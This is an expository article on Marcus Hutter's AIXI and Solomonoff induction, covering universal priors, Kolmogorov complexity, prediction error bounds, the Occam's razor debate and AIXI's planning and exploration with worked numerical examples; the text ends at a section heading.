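# AIXI and Solomonoff induction: universal prediction, action, and the modelling of other agents

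## What problem does the theory set out to solve?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as the centre of a theory he calls universal artificial intelligence. It combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue when the process producing it is unknown. Sequential decision theory is a method for choosing actions whose consequences extend over many steps, but it requires the probabilities of those consequences to be given. Together they describe an agent that starts without knowing the rules of its world, learns them from experience, and acts to maximise its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to define what it means to act well in an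 unknown world, and they prove theorems about it.

### An agent, an environment and a sum of rewards

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts with an agent and an environment that interact in a loop of time steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a percept consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. Mathematically, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after every history and action, and μ denotes the true environment. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two computers that pass symbols to each other on shared tapes while each keeps a private working memory. None of the agent's computation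 takes place inside the environment, which is a simplification for any agent with a body.

Take a commuter who chooses every morning between an umbrella and sunglasses. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, attaches a small table of losses to this choice. Subtracting each loss from one turns the table into rewards:

| | Sunny day | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.9 | 0.7 |
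| Sunglasses | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In one possible history, the commuter takes the umbrella on Monday, it rains, and the reward is 0.7. On Tuesday the commuter takes the sunglasses, the sun shines, and the reward is 1.0. "Take the umbrella if it rained yesterday" is an example of a policy. Suppose the commuter knows that rain falls with probability p every day, regardless of the history. The umbrella then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.2p and the sunglasses 1 − p, so the umbrella is the better choice when p exceeds 1/8. At a 10 percent chance of rain, the sunglasses are slightly better, with an expected reward of 0.90 against 0.88.

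Comparing today's expected rewards is enough here because the choice doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. It is no longer enough if anyone caught in the rain without an umbrella spends the next day ill in bed, with a reward of 0. Over two days, each with a 10 percent chance of rain, taking the umbrella on the first morning brings an expected 0.88. Sunglasses are best on the second day, since there is no third day to consider, and they add 0.90 for a total of 1.78. Taking sunglasses on the first morning brings 0.90, but the second day's 0.90 is available only if the first stays dry, so it adds just 0.81 for a total of 1.71. The umbrella is now the right choice on the first morning, although its expected reward for that day is lower.

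The value of a policy in an environment is a total of this kind, the expected sum of future rewards:

V = E[ r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m ]

Here k is the present step, m is the last step that counts, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Some versions discount rewards, so that distant ones count for less. The agent's horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account, which was two days for the commuter.

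The commuter's best first move depends on the best second move. The general method therefore starts at the last step, finds the best action after every possible history, and works backwards to the present. A program can do this if the horizon and the sets of actions and percepts are finite and μ is computable. Chess is the standard example. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an exhaustive search of the game gives perfect play, although it would take too much computation to run in practice. Hutter uses chess to show why an agent should maximise the whole sum of rewards. If the only reward comes with a won game, an agent that looked one reward ahead would play terribly. He doesn't claim that any of this is new, as decision theory had long since solved the case of the known environment.

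Hutter departs from most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, by letting decisions depend on the entire history. The usual algorithms summarise the past in a "state" that recurs, so a program can record how well an action worked each time it was tried in that state. Hutter considers an agent that sees through something like a video camera. He gives rough figures of up to 2^32 steps (about four billion) for its lifetime and 2^65536 for the possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice and can never try everything. It has to learn from situations that are only similar to the present one, so the theory needs some account of similarity.

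### When the agent does not know the rules

If the commuter is in a foreign city with no weather forecast, they don't have the probability of rain that the calculation needs. Catt compares this to starting an unfamiliar video game. The player makes bad moves at first, because they don't know what the moves do, and gradually narrows down which game it is.

Bayesian statistics has a standard way of handling such ignorance. For example, you might have a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten. You cannot tell which, so you give each hypothesis a weight of one half. The probability of heads on the next toss is the weighted average, ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7. After the toss, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If the coin lands heads, the weight of the biased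 hypothesis rises to 9/14, about 0.64, and the probability of heads on the following toss rises to about 0.76. If it lands tails, that weight falls to one sixth and the probability of heads falls to about 0.57.

A weighted average of this sort is called a mixture. A mixture of environments is useful for the decision problem because it is itself an environment, since it also gives a probability to the next percept after every history and action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Bayesian approach as replacing the unknown true distribution with a weighted mixture and leaving the rest of the decision theory unchanged.

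The commuter can do this at once. If heads stands for a dry day, the city has either a 50 percent or a 10 percent chance of rain, and the two possibilities start with equal weights. This leaves out the illness rule to keep the sums short. The mixture puts rain at 30 percent, well above one in eight, so the commuter takes the umbrella. Each dry day multiplies the odds in favour of the dry climate by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After four dry days the mixture still puts rain at 13.5 percent, but after five it puts rain at 12 percent, and the commuter switches to sunglasses. The commuter learns through this reweighting alone, without a separate learning procedure.

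But suppose the city's weather strictly alternates between dry and wet days. Neither coin describes that pattern. Over time the weights shift to the fair coin, and the mixture keeps predicting a 50 percent chance of rain every morning, although a child could predict the weather perfectly after a fortnight. A Bayesian agent can only learn what its hypotheses contain, so the choice of hypotheses matters a great deal, and Bayes' rule doesn't help with it. Hutter also notes in his lecture slides that the rule specifies how to revise a prior (the weights before any evidence) but not how to choose one.

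Two old maxims suggest an answer. The first, which the literature credits to Epicurus, is to keep every theory that fits the observations. The second, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest of them. Catt illustrates both with the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which begin the decimal expansions of both π and 355/113. The next digit is 2 in both expansions, but the one after is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Rejecting either early would be a mistake, and infinitely many other continuations also fit. Hutter's slides give an example in which one rule seems much simpler than the other. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 continues with 5 if the rule is to count, and with 29 if the rule is n⁴ − 10n³ + 35n² − 49n + 24. Both rules fit the data exactly. Almost everyone says 5 because the other rule contains so many arbitrary numbers, but this intuition does not yet provide a way to measure simplicity.

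### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used the theory of computation to assign prior probabilities to sequences of symbols. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program, given to it as a string of bits. A sequence's prior probability depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it, with shorter inputs giving higher probability.

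In the theory of agents, a hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Each program is a complete, deterministic world. Hutter argues that chance needs no separate treatment, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The class of programs is enormous and includes the alternating weather. But all programs can be put in a single list, and no such list could cover every infinite sequence, so most sequences have no program. The theory therefore assumes that some program could compute the world's probabilities. Catt calls this a weak assumption, which seems fair for weather, board games and most of physics as scientists model it.

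Length of program then gives the measure of simplicity. Here are two strings of forty bits:

```
0101010101010101010101010101010101010101
0110100011101011000010111100100110100111
```

A program that prints the first string needs little more than the instruction "print 01 twenty times". The obvious program for the second contains the whole string and copies it out. At forty bits the two programs differ little in length, because any program has some overhead. At a million bits the first program is hardly longer than before, since it only has to hold a larger number, but a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

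The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where U is the universal machine, p a program and ℓ(p) its length. K can differ sharply from how a string looks. The digits of π appear patternless, and each digit seems to turn up about a tenth of the time, yet a short program prints as many of them as anyone wants.

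K depends on the choice of universal machine, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every string and roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference hardly matters for long strings but can dominate K for short ones. K is also impossible to compute. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest that has printed x so far, which gives estimates that never increase. But a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print x.

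Hutter relies on the difference between the complexity of data and the complexity of the rule behind it. A million tosses of a fair coin make a very complex string, but the hypothesis that a fair coin produced it is very simple. He supposes that the real world is similar, noisy but governed by rules that can be written down briefly. The theory therefore gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so every extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. Solomonoff's universal prior is essentially the mixture of all computable hypotheses with these weights.

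The commuter in the city of alternating weather could learn the pattern this way. If the rule "dry, wet, dry, wet" takes twenty more bits to write down than "toss a fair coin", it starts with about a millionth of the fair coin's weight. But the rule gives each day's actual weather probability one, while the coin gives it one half, so the rule's weight relative to the coin's doubles every day. After twenty days the two weights are about equal, and from then on the rule has the larger weight.

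### From Solomonoff to AIXI

Solomonoff described the idea in a 1960 report, before his two-part paper of 1964, which by its own account offers few rigorous results. In 1968 he found a proof that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, but he did not publish it until 1978. Andrei Kolmogorov, who was more interested in what makes a sequence random than in prediction, independently reached the same measure of complexity and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin's papers followed from 1966. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with being first and reports that his work drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. By then the measure was more likely to be named after Kolmogorov, and it is now called Kolmogorov complexity.

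All of this concerned a predictor that does not influence the sequence it predicts. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended the universal prior to sequences that respond to actions and substituted it for the unknown μ in the decision problem, which gives AIXI. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) set out the theory at length. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a gentler textbook of about 500 pages that also covers the two decades of work since.

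In his 2000 report, Hutter claims to solve the problem of the unknown environment "formally", meaning that he gives a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the solution. The solution need not be computable. Hutter defends setting aside computational limits by arguing that unlimited computing power would solve some problems but not others. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has precisely defined those problems. He proposes AIXI as a way to define the problem. In 2012 he described it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Catt calls it a gold standard, much as exhaustive search was useless in practice but defined what chess programs were approximating.

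How good a standard it is depends partly on a premise that precedes the mathematics. Hutter holds that most if not all facets of intelligence amount to maximising some measure of success, which the agent receives as reward. He offers this as plausible but does not prove it. The formalism also takes the rewards as given. The commuter's table came from outside the calculation, and if soaked clothes had been given a value of 0.95, the same calculation would have led the commuter to take sunglasses in heavy rain.

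## How does Solomonoff induction predict what comes next?

Solomonoff induction involves no actions, so a history is just the sequence of symbols seen so far. For simplicity, the symbols here are bits, with 1 for a dry day and 0 for a wet one. The unknown true source, μ, gives the probability of the next bit after every history. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that most inductive problems fit this format. For example, classifying a new photograph as a cat or a dog becomes predicting the next symbol in a sequence that lists each old photograph followed by its label, and then the new photograph.

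### Random programs and weighted hypotheses

Solomonoff's distribution M comes from feeding random bits to a universal machine. The machine has to be of a type called monotone, which reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output from left to right without erasing any of it. Toss a fair coin for every input bit. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The tosses spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is a sum over programs:

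M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if it would no longer print all of x without its last bit. This condition avoids counting the same program again with useless bits attached. The probability that a 1 follows x is the share of M(x) that belongs to the longer string x1:

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the formula without coin tosses, by giving equal weight to all programs of some large length L. There are 2^(L−3) ways to pad a three-bit program to length L without changing its output, so its padded versions make up one eighth of all programs of that length.

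A universal machine could have a program 010 that prints ones for ever and an instruction 00 that copies all further input to the output. If we ignore its other programs for now, five ones can come from 010, with probability 1/8, or from 0011111, with probability 1/128, so M(11111) = 17/128. The copying program needs one more bit to print six ones, so M(111111) = 1/8 + 1/256 = 33/256. The probability that a sixth one follows the first five is the second number divided by the first, which is 33/34, or about 0.97.

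The universal mixture ξ produces the same numbers from weighted hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), over all hypotheses ν in the class

K here counts only programs that mark their own end, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below one. On the imaginary machine, "all ones" has a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. The instruction 00 copies random input to the output, so it acts as a fair coin, with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4. The coin starts with twice the weight of "all ones", but each 1 that appears halves that ratio.

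| Ones seen so far | Odds of "all ones" against the fair coin | Probability that the next bit is a one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 512 to 1 | 0.999 |

At odds of 16 to 1 for "all ones", the next bit is a one with probability (16 × 1 + 1 × ½)/17, which is 33/34 again. If the sixth bit is a zero, "all ones" is permanently ruled out, and the coin gives every later bit a 50 percent chance of being a one. On a complete universal machine, other programs would then gain weight, such as one that prints five ones followed by zeros.

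M and ξ agree in general for the same reason as in the example. A program can turn random input bits into the output of any random source in the class, just as the copying instruction turns them into coin tosses. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the two as equal up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, uses a sharper theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. By this theorem, varying the universal machine in the definition of M yields exactly the same set of predictors as varying the weights in the mixture, as long as a program can approach those weights from below. Choosing a machine is therefore choosing a prior. A later section discusses how much this choice matters.

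### Why some of the probability goes missing

The obvious class of hypotheses is the computable measures. A measure is a source whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to one, and it is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities to any precision. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a mixture over this class exists mathematically and that its predictions converge to those of any computable source. However, no program can list all the measures in the class.

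To see why, suppose that some program did list all the computable measures and nothing else. Another program could then compute the mixture to any precision and build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the mixture gives a probability of no more than about one half. Since a program prints this sequence, the list contains the measure that predicts it with certainty, and the mixture must therefore approach certainty on it too. But the probability the mixture gives to each next bit never gets much above one half, so no program can produce such a list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a logic of induction. It shows that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

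Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970 by moving to a larger class that a program can list. Its members are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure may assign less probability to the two continuations of a string than to the string itself:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach each of its values through estimates that never decrease, though one can't tell from the estimates alone how far they are from the true value.

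M has both properties because of how programs behave. M(x) can be estimated by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a minimal program of ℓ bits has printed x, so the total can only rise. But some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and there is no general way to detect them. A list of all monotone machines has to include such cases.

The larger class has the advantage of containing its own mixture, since ξ is lower semicomputable too. Putnam's construction doesn't rule this out, because it needs to establish that some probability is at most about one half, which can't be done with an estimate that may still rise. Each prediction M(1 | x) is approximated by a quotient of two rising estimates. The quotient can go up or down, so in general the prediction is only limit computable.

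Adding a third program to the imaginary machine shows how the predicted probabilities of a one and a zero can sum to less than 1. The new program, 011, prints two ones and then runs for ever without printing anything more. M(11) is now 5/16, with 1/8 from "all ones", 1/16 from the coin and 1/8 from the new program. The new program contributes nothing to any longer string, so M(111) = 5/32 and M(110) = 1/32. Dividing each by M(11) gives a probability of 0.5 for a one and 0.1 for a zero. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that the machine prints nothing more.

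Normalisation removes the gap by dividing both predictions by their sum. A one then gets 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, and a zero gets about 0.17, exactly as if the program that stops were absent. Repeating this at every step gives a proper measure. Because the division never lowers a prediction, this measure never assigns a sequence less probability than M does, so the guarantees in the next part also hold for it.

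Some researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the probability that the data stop, or even that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if any prediction problem can take the form of a binary sequence, the end of the world could be written into the sequence as well. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal requirement for getting a class with a universal member, and he questions what the requirement achieves, since the resulting predictions are not computable anyway. The mixture over computable measures is simpler, loses no probability and is just as reliable on computable sources. This is a strong objection to the claim that Levin's class is the natural one, but it does not affect the theorems about prediction, which need only a property that both mixtures have.

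### What dominance guarantees

That property is dominance. All terms in the sum that defines ξ are zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the true source:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), for every string x

In the example with two hypotheses, "all ones" has weight 1/8 and assigns probability 1 to five ones. The mixture must therefore assign them a probability of at least 1/8, or 16/128, and it assigns 17/128. The same inequality holds for M up to a constant factor, which adds a constant to the bounds below.

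The dominance inequality most directly limits the mixture's logarithmic loss, a penalty of −log₂ q for giving probability q to the bit that actually appears. The penalty is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is one half, and 3 bits when q is one eighth. The penalties over a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability assigned to the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality therefore shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most K(ν) bits. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds for every sequence, whatever its source.

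A bound on the distance from the true probabilities takes two more steps. Write the inequality as

ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each bit. Now average over the sequences that μ generates. Each term becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a one. Hence

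Σ E[ ( ξ(1 | history) − μ(1 | history) )² ] ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

where the sum runs over all steps, without end. This is the result that Solomonoff published in 1978. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. An infinite series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers shrink towards zero, so with probability one the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The expected number of steps at which the prediction is wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, because each such step uses up at least 0.01 of the total.

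Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that the total error is very unlikely to be far above the bound on its average. A bound on the average alone would allow much larger errors on a few sequences. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. At a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected total of these distances is at most about 693. By their inequality, the chance that the total reaches 714 is below one in 20,000, and the chance of larger totals falls exponentially.

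A source with no randomness assigns probability one to the sequence that actually appears, so ξ must assign every initial part of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the probabilities ξ gives to the successive bits. Each time ξ gives the true next bit a probability below one half, the product shrinks by more than half. This can happen at most K times, because otherwise the product would fall below 2^(−K).

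If a sequence has a complexity of 1,000 bits, then the predictor gives the true next bit a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence is infinite. It gives the true next bit a probability below 0.9 at most about 6,600 times. Rathmanner and Hutter mention the sequence of every 74th digit in the binary expansion of π. A fairly short program can generate this sequence, so the predictor eventually gets almost every digit right.

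Someone who uses ξ to guess the next bit from a deterministic source will be wrong at most 1,000 times. If the source is a fair coin, the guesses will keep being wrong half the time, even with perfect knowledge of μ. In that case, the squared-error bound guarantees only that the predicted probability of each outcome converges to 1/2.

### What the bounds leave open

These totals don't determine when the errors will occur. A source could print ones for the first 2^100 steps, then 900 patternless bits, then ones again. Its complexity can be about 1,000 bits, because 2^100, though large, has a short description. The predictor does very well for the first 2^100 steps, which is longer than anyone could wait, and then does little better than guessing for the next 900.

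A bound on future errors depends on what the history has already revealed. Rathmanner and Hutter give one in terms of Hellinger distance. After a history x of n bits, the expected total from then on is at most

( K(μ | x) + K(n) ) ln 2, plus a constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can read x as it runs. Their example is a source that sends the same image over and over, with an image complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows for roughly a million errors. Once the image has appeared in full, a short program can copy it from the history, and only a small allowance remains. But for the source that changes after 2^100 steps, the history contains no hint of the 900 bits and K(μ | x) stays high. The bound therefore doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, which is the assumption David Hume found impossible to justify without circularity.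 It shows what the predictor gains if the future does. Since K is not computable, the predictor also cannot use the formula to work out how many errors still lie ahead.

The probability of an error at a particular step can rise even as observations accumulate. After n ones, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program for "n ones, then a zero" has to contain the number n. A million has a much shorter description than 982,093, so M gives an exception more probability after a million ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that this looks absurd, but argue that both probabilities are tiny and that people seldom know exactly how many observations they have made. If you have seen roughly a million black ravens, averaging over the possible counts evens out these differences.

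Convergence "with probability one" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. One might hope that these are all atypical sequences, such as endless heads from a fair coin. The usual way to exclude atypical sequences is to require Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to μ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out. Equivalently, M(x) never exceeds some fixed multiple of μ(x) along the sequence. It would be natural for M to converge on all such sequences, and a textbook gave a claimed proof that it does.

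Hutter and Muchnik report an error in the proof and show that the claim fails for at least some universal machines. They construct a sequence that is random for the fair coin and a version of M whose predictions on that sequence never converge to one half. Their result does not rule out other versions of M that converge on every random sequence. They also build a predictor that always converges, but it lacks universal dominance. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes predicting with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far, which keeps the sum of squared errors finite on every random sequence. In practice the failure matters little, because a real fair coin produces one of the exceptional sequences with probability zero. But it does rule out a guarantee for each individual random sequence, which a reader might take Solomonoff's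 theorem to provide.

Data without a computable source are a more serious problem, because the convergence theorem assumes one. The assumption is sometimes easy to relax, as with a coin whose probability of heads no program can compute. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable. Laplace's rule of succession predicts such a coin well. After s heads and f tails, it puts the probability that the next toss is heads at (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The rule is computable and simple, so M dominates it. Rathmanner and Hutter use this to show that M's expected logarithmic loss is at most a constant worse than that of Laplace's rule, whatever the coin's bias. M's total distance from the truth is no longer bounded by a fixed number, because the shortfall of Laplace's rule grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, but the shortfall per toss goes to zero.

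On any sequence, M's total loss is almost as low as that of the best computable predictor, but this guarantee is of little use if no computable predictor does well. For example, one can apply Putnam's construction to M itself by always choosing a next bit to which M gives probability at most one half. No program generates the resulting sequence, and M never predicts it better than a coin toss would.

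Prediction is harder to judge when only part of a sequence follows a computable rule. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, reports a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that plain M can fail to learn this repetition, whereas the normalised version learns all computable patterns of this kind. Normalisation therefore affects what the predictor can learn, and it matters again when the data come partly from another agent.

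### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Scientists prefer simple theories, a preference that may lead to the truth or may only be convenient. Rathmanner and Hutter believe Solomonoff induction offers a fundamental justification for it. Their derivation of M treats all programs of the same length alike, in the spirit of Epicurus, without assuming a preference for simplicity. The preference emerges because a program that is one bit shorter has twice as many padded versions. The shortest program for x contributes so much that M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)). The convergence theorem shows that this predictor, which favours simplicity, succeeds on every computable source.

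The derivation starts from indifference between programs. This is a substantial choice, because indifference between sequences would make learning impossible. If all strings of n bits have the same probability, 2^(−n), then the next bit is a one with probability one half after any history. This is the setting of the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible data. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the setting is absurd, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks a white one is just as likely to come next. They are probably right about ravens, but their reply relies on what experience has taught us about a structured world, so it can't show that the preference for simplicity follows from indifference alone.

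Sterkenburg's 2016 paper sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, and that they are reliable whenever the source is effective, his term for lower semicomputable. The conclusion is that predictors with this preference are reliable in essentially every case. He then uses the theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to redescribe the predictors as exactly those Bayesian mixtures that use effective weights and give positive weight to every effective source and to nothing else.

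Any Bayesian mixture over a countable class, simple or not, is reliable if the true source belongs to the class. Under the new description, the argument is that a predictor that assumes an effective source will do well if the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory's real content is this assumption of effectiveness, and that describing it in terms of simplicity only restates the assumption.

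Suppose the fair coin keeps its weight of 2^(−2) on the imaginary machine, but "all ones" has a weight of 2^(−1003) instead of 2^(−3), as though it were an extraordinarily complicated idea. The predictor would then need to see 1,001 ones in a row before the two hypotheses had equal weight. After that, its predictions would converge just as before. They do so as long as the true hypothesis starts with some positive weight.

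A defender can answer that simplicity saves a thousand extra observations. The error bound is proportional to K(μ), so low complexity means fast learning. No rival prior could do much better overall. Suppose a rival puts half its weight on one hypothesis with a complexity of 1,000 bits. If that hypothesis is true, the rival's expected squared errors add up to at most 0.35, against a bound of 347 for ξ. But any program for this prior needs about 1,000 bits to specify the favoured hypothesis. In general, the universal prior's disadvantage against a rival is at most the length of the rival's description, plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly claim that other reasonable priors give roughly the same or weaker bounds.

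I found no comparable result showing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and the speed argument also has a limit.

The choice of universal machine can make the description of any given hypothesis short or long. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor favours simplicity under some method of description. Advice to prefer short descriptions therefore has little content until the method is specified, and the convergence theorem doesn't help choose one because it holds for every universal machine.

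Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, meaning ones that a common compression algorithm can shorten. They suggested that the optimality of Solomonoff induction might help to explain why trained networks generalise so well. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but doubts the explanation. By Putnam's argument, any predictor that runs on a computer fails on some computable sequences, so it cannot have the guarantee that makes Solomonoff's predictor special. An explanation would need to show why this particular preference for simplicity suits the data that people give to networks.

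The remaining assumption, effectiveness, is easier to defend than a general claim that the world is simple. One defence is that nature itself is computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. Another restricts predictors instead of nature. If every method that people could ever use is computable, then ξ does nearly as well as any of them on any data, whatever nature is like. The weakness of this defence is that people couldn't use ξ itself. The theorems do support a limited form of Occam's razor. Someone who fixes a machine in advance and gives weight to every program on it will lose little if the source has a short program on that machine. Whether the sources we meet have short programs is an empirical question that the theorems don't resolve.

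## How does AIXI choose an action?

AIXI plans backwards from the last step, as the commuter did, but it uses the universal mixture where the commuter used known probabilities. Write a_k for the action at step k, e_k for the percept that follows it and r_k for the reward in that percept. At step k the earlier actions and percepts are already fixed, and the agent takes the action

a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(e_k) max_(a_(k+1)) Σ_(e_(k+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) [ r_k + … + r_m ] × ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m)

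where argmax means "the action that makes the rest of the expression largest", and

ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that print e_1 … e_m when they read a_1 … a_m

### Reading the formula from the inside out

The innermost part is the sum over programs. The sum excludes any program that would have printed anything other than the actual history. The remaining programs keep their original weights. Bayes' rule would also divide these weights by their total, but this would divide every action's value by the same number, so it can't change which action is best.

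The formula multiplies the total reward of each possible future by the combined weight of the programs that would produce it. The sum over e_m averages over the possible last percepts, and the maximum over a_m picks the last action with the highest average. The same two operations repeat for each earlier step, back to the present.

Sums and maxima have to alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. If all the maxima came first, the commuter would have to decide on Monday whether to carry an umbrella on Friday, without being able to take into account the weather in between. Putting all the sums first would assume that the commuter knew the week's weather in advance.

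Hutter also gives a version without the alternation. For each policy, AIXI takes the total reward the policy would collect in each program that fits the history, multiplies it by that program's weight, and adds up the results. It then follows the policy with the highest sum. Hutter proves that the two versions choose the same actions. Neither is practical, because two actions and four percepts give about a billion possible futures of ten steps, and no program can compute the exact weights.

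### Actions as inputs

In ξ, the actions appear to the right of the bar, so a program takes them as input and doesn't have to predict them. It therefore gains no weight by matching the agent's habits. If the agent also assigned probabilities to its own actions, choosing sunglasses would count as evidence about whatever process produced both the choice and the weather. With actions as inputs, choosing one doesn't change the programs' weights, which change only when the next percept arrives. Hutter mentions the alternative, in which the universal distribution also covers actions, but leaves it open. A later section covers agents that predict their own actions.

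Each percept a program outputs may depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones. Hutter calls such programs chronological. Without this restriction, a program could read Tuesday's action before printing Monday's weather. Tuesday's action could then change which programs fit Monday's record, so the probability of Monday's weather would be undefined until Tuesday.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem also holds in this setting, but only along the history that the agent produces. It doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent doesn't take, since the history contains no test of them. What AIXI learns about an action therefore depends on whether it tries that action.

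### Exploration without an exploration rule

Suppose only two environments still fit the history. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in both. A risky action always gives a reward of 1 in one environment, whose program is 3 bits long, and always gives 0 in the other, whose program is 2 bits long. The environments have weights 1/8 and 1/4, so the agent assigns probability 1/3 to the one where the risky action gives a reward of 1.

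Over a single step, the expected reward is 1/3 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one. The safe action gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing by taking it. An agent that maximised only its next expected reward would therefore keep taking the safe action forever.

Over m steps, staying safe brings m/2. If the agent tries the risky action first, the reward shows which environment it is in. With probability 1/3 it receives 1 and goes on to collect m in total. With probability 2/3 it receives 0, switches to the safe action and collects (m − 1)/2. The value of trying is

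m/3 + (2/3) × (m − 1)/2 = (2m − 1)/3

| Steps left | Stay safe | Try the risky action first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 66.33 |

When m exceeds 2, the agent explores, and it does so immediately because each step of delay lowers its expected total reward by 1/6. Many reinforcement learning programs need a separate rule for exploration, such as taking a random action one time in twenty, but AIXI has none. It calculates an action's value by maximising over later actions, given what the agent will have observed by then, so the value of information is already included.

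How much the agent explores depends on its prior. If the program for the environment that rewards the risky action were 13 bits long, the odds against that environment would be 2,048 to 1, and the agent would try the action only with more than 2,048 steps left. Exploration also depends on how much reward a failed trial loses, which here is only one step's worth. If the risky action in the bad environment ended all future reward, then with the original odds trying it would be worth m/3, against m/2 for the safe action, and the agent would stay safe however many steps were left. The next section covers what this means for the claim that AIXI is optimal.

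### Prediction, games and search as special cases

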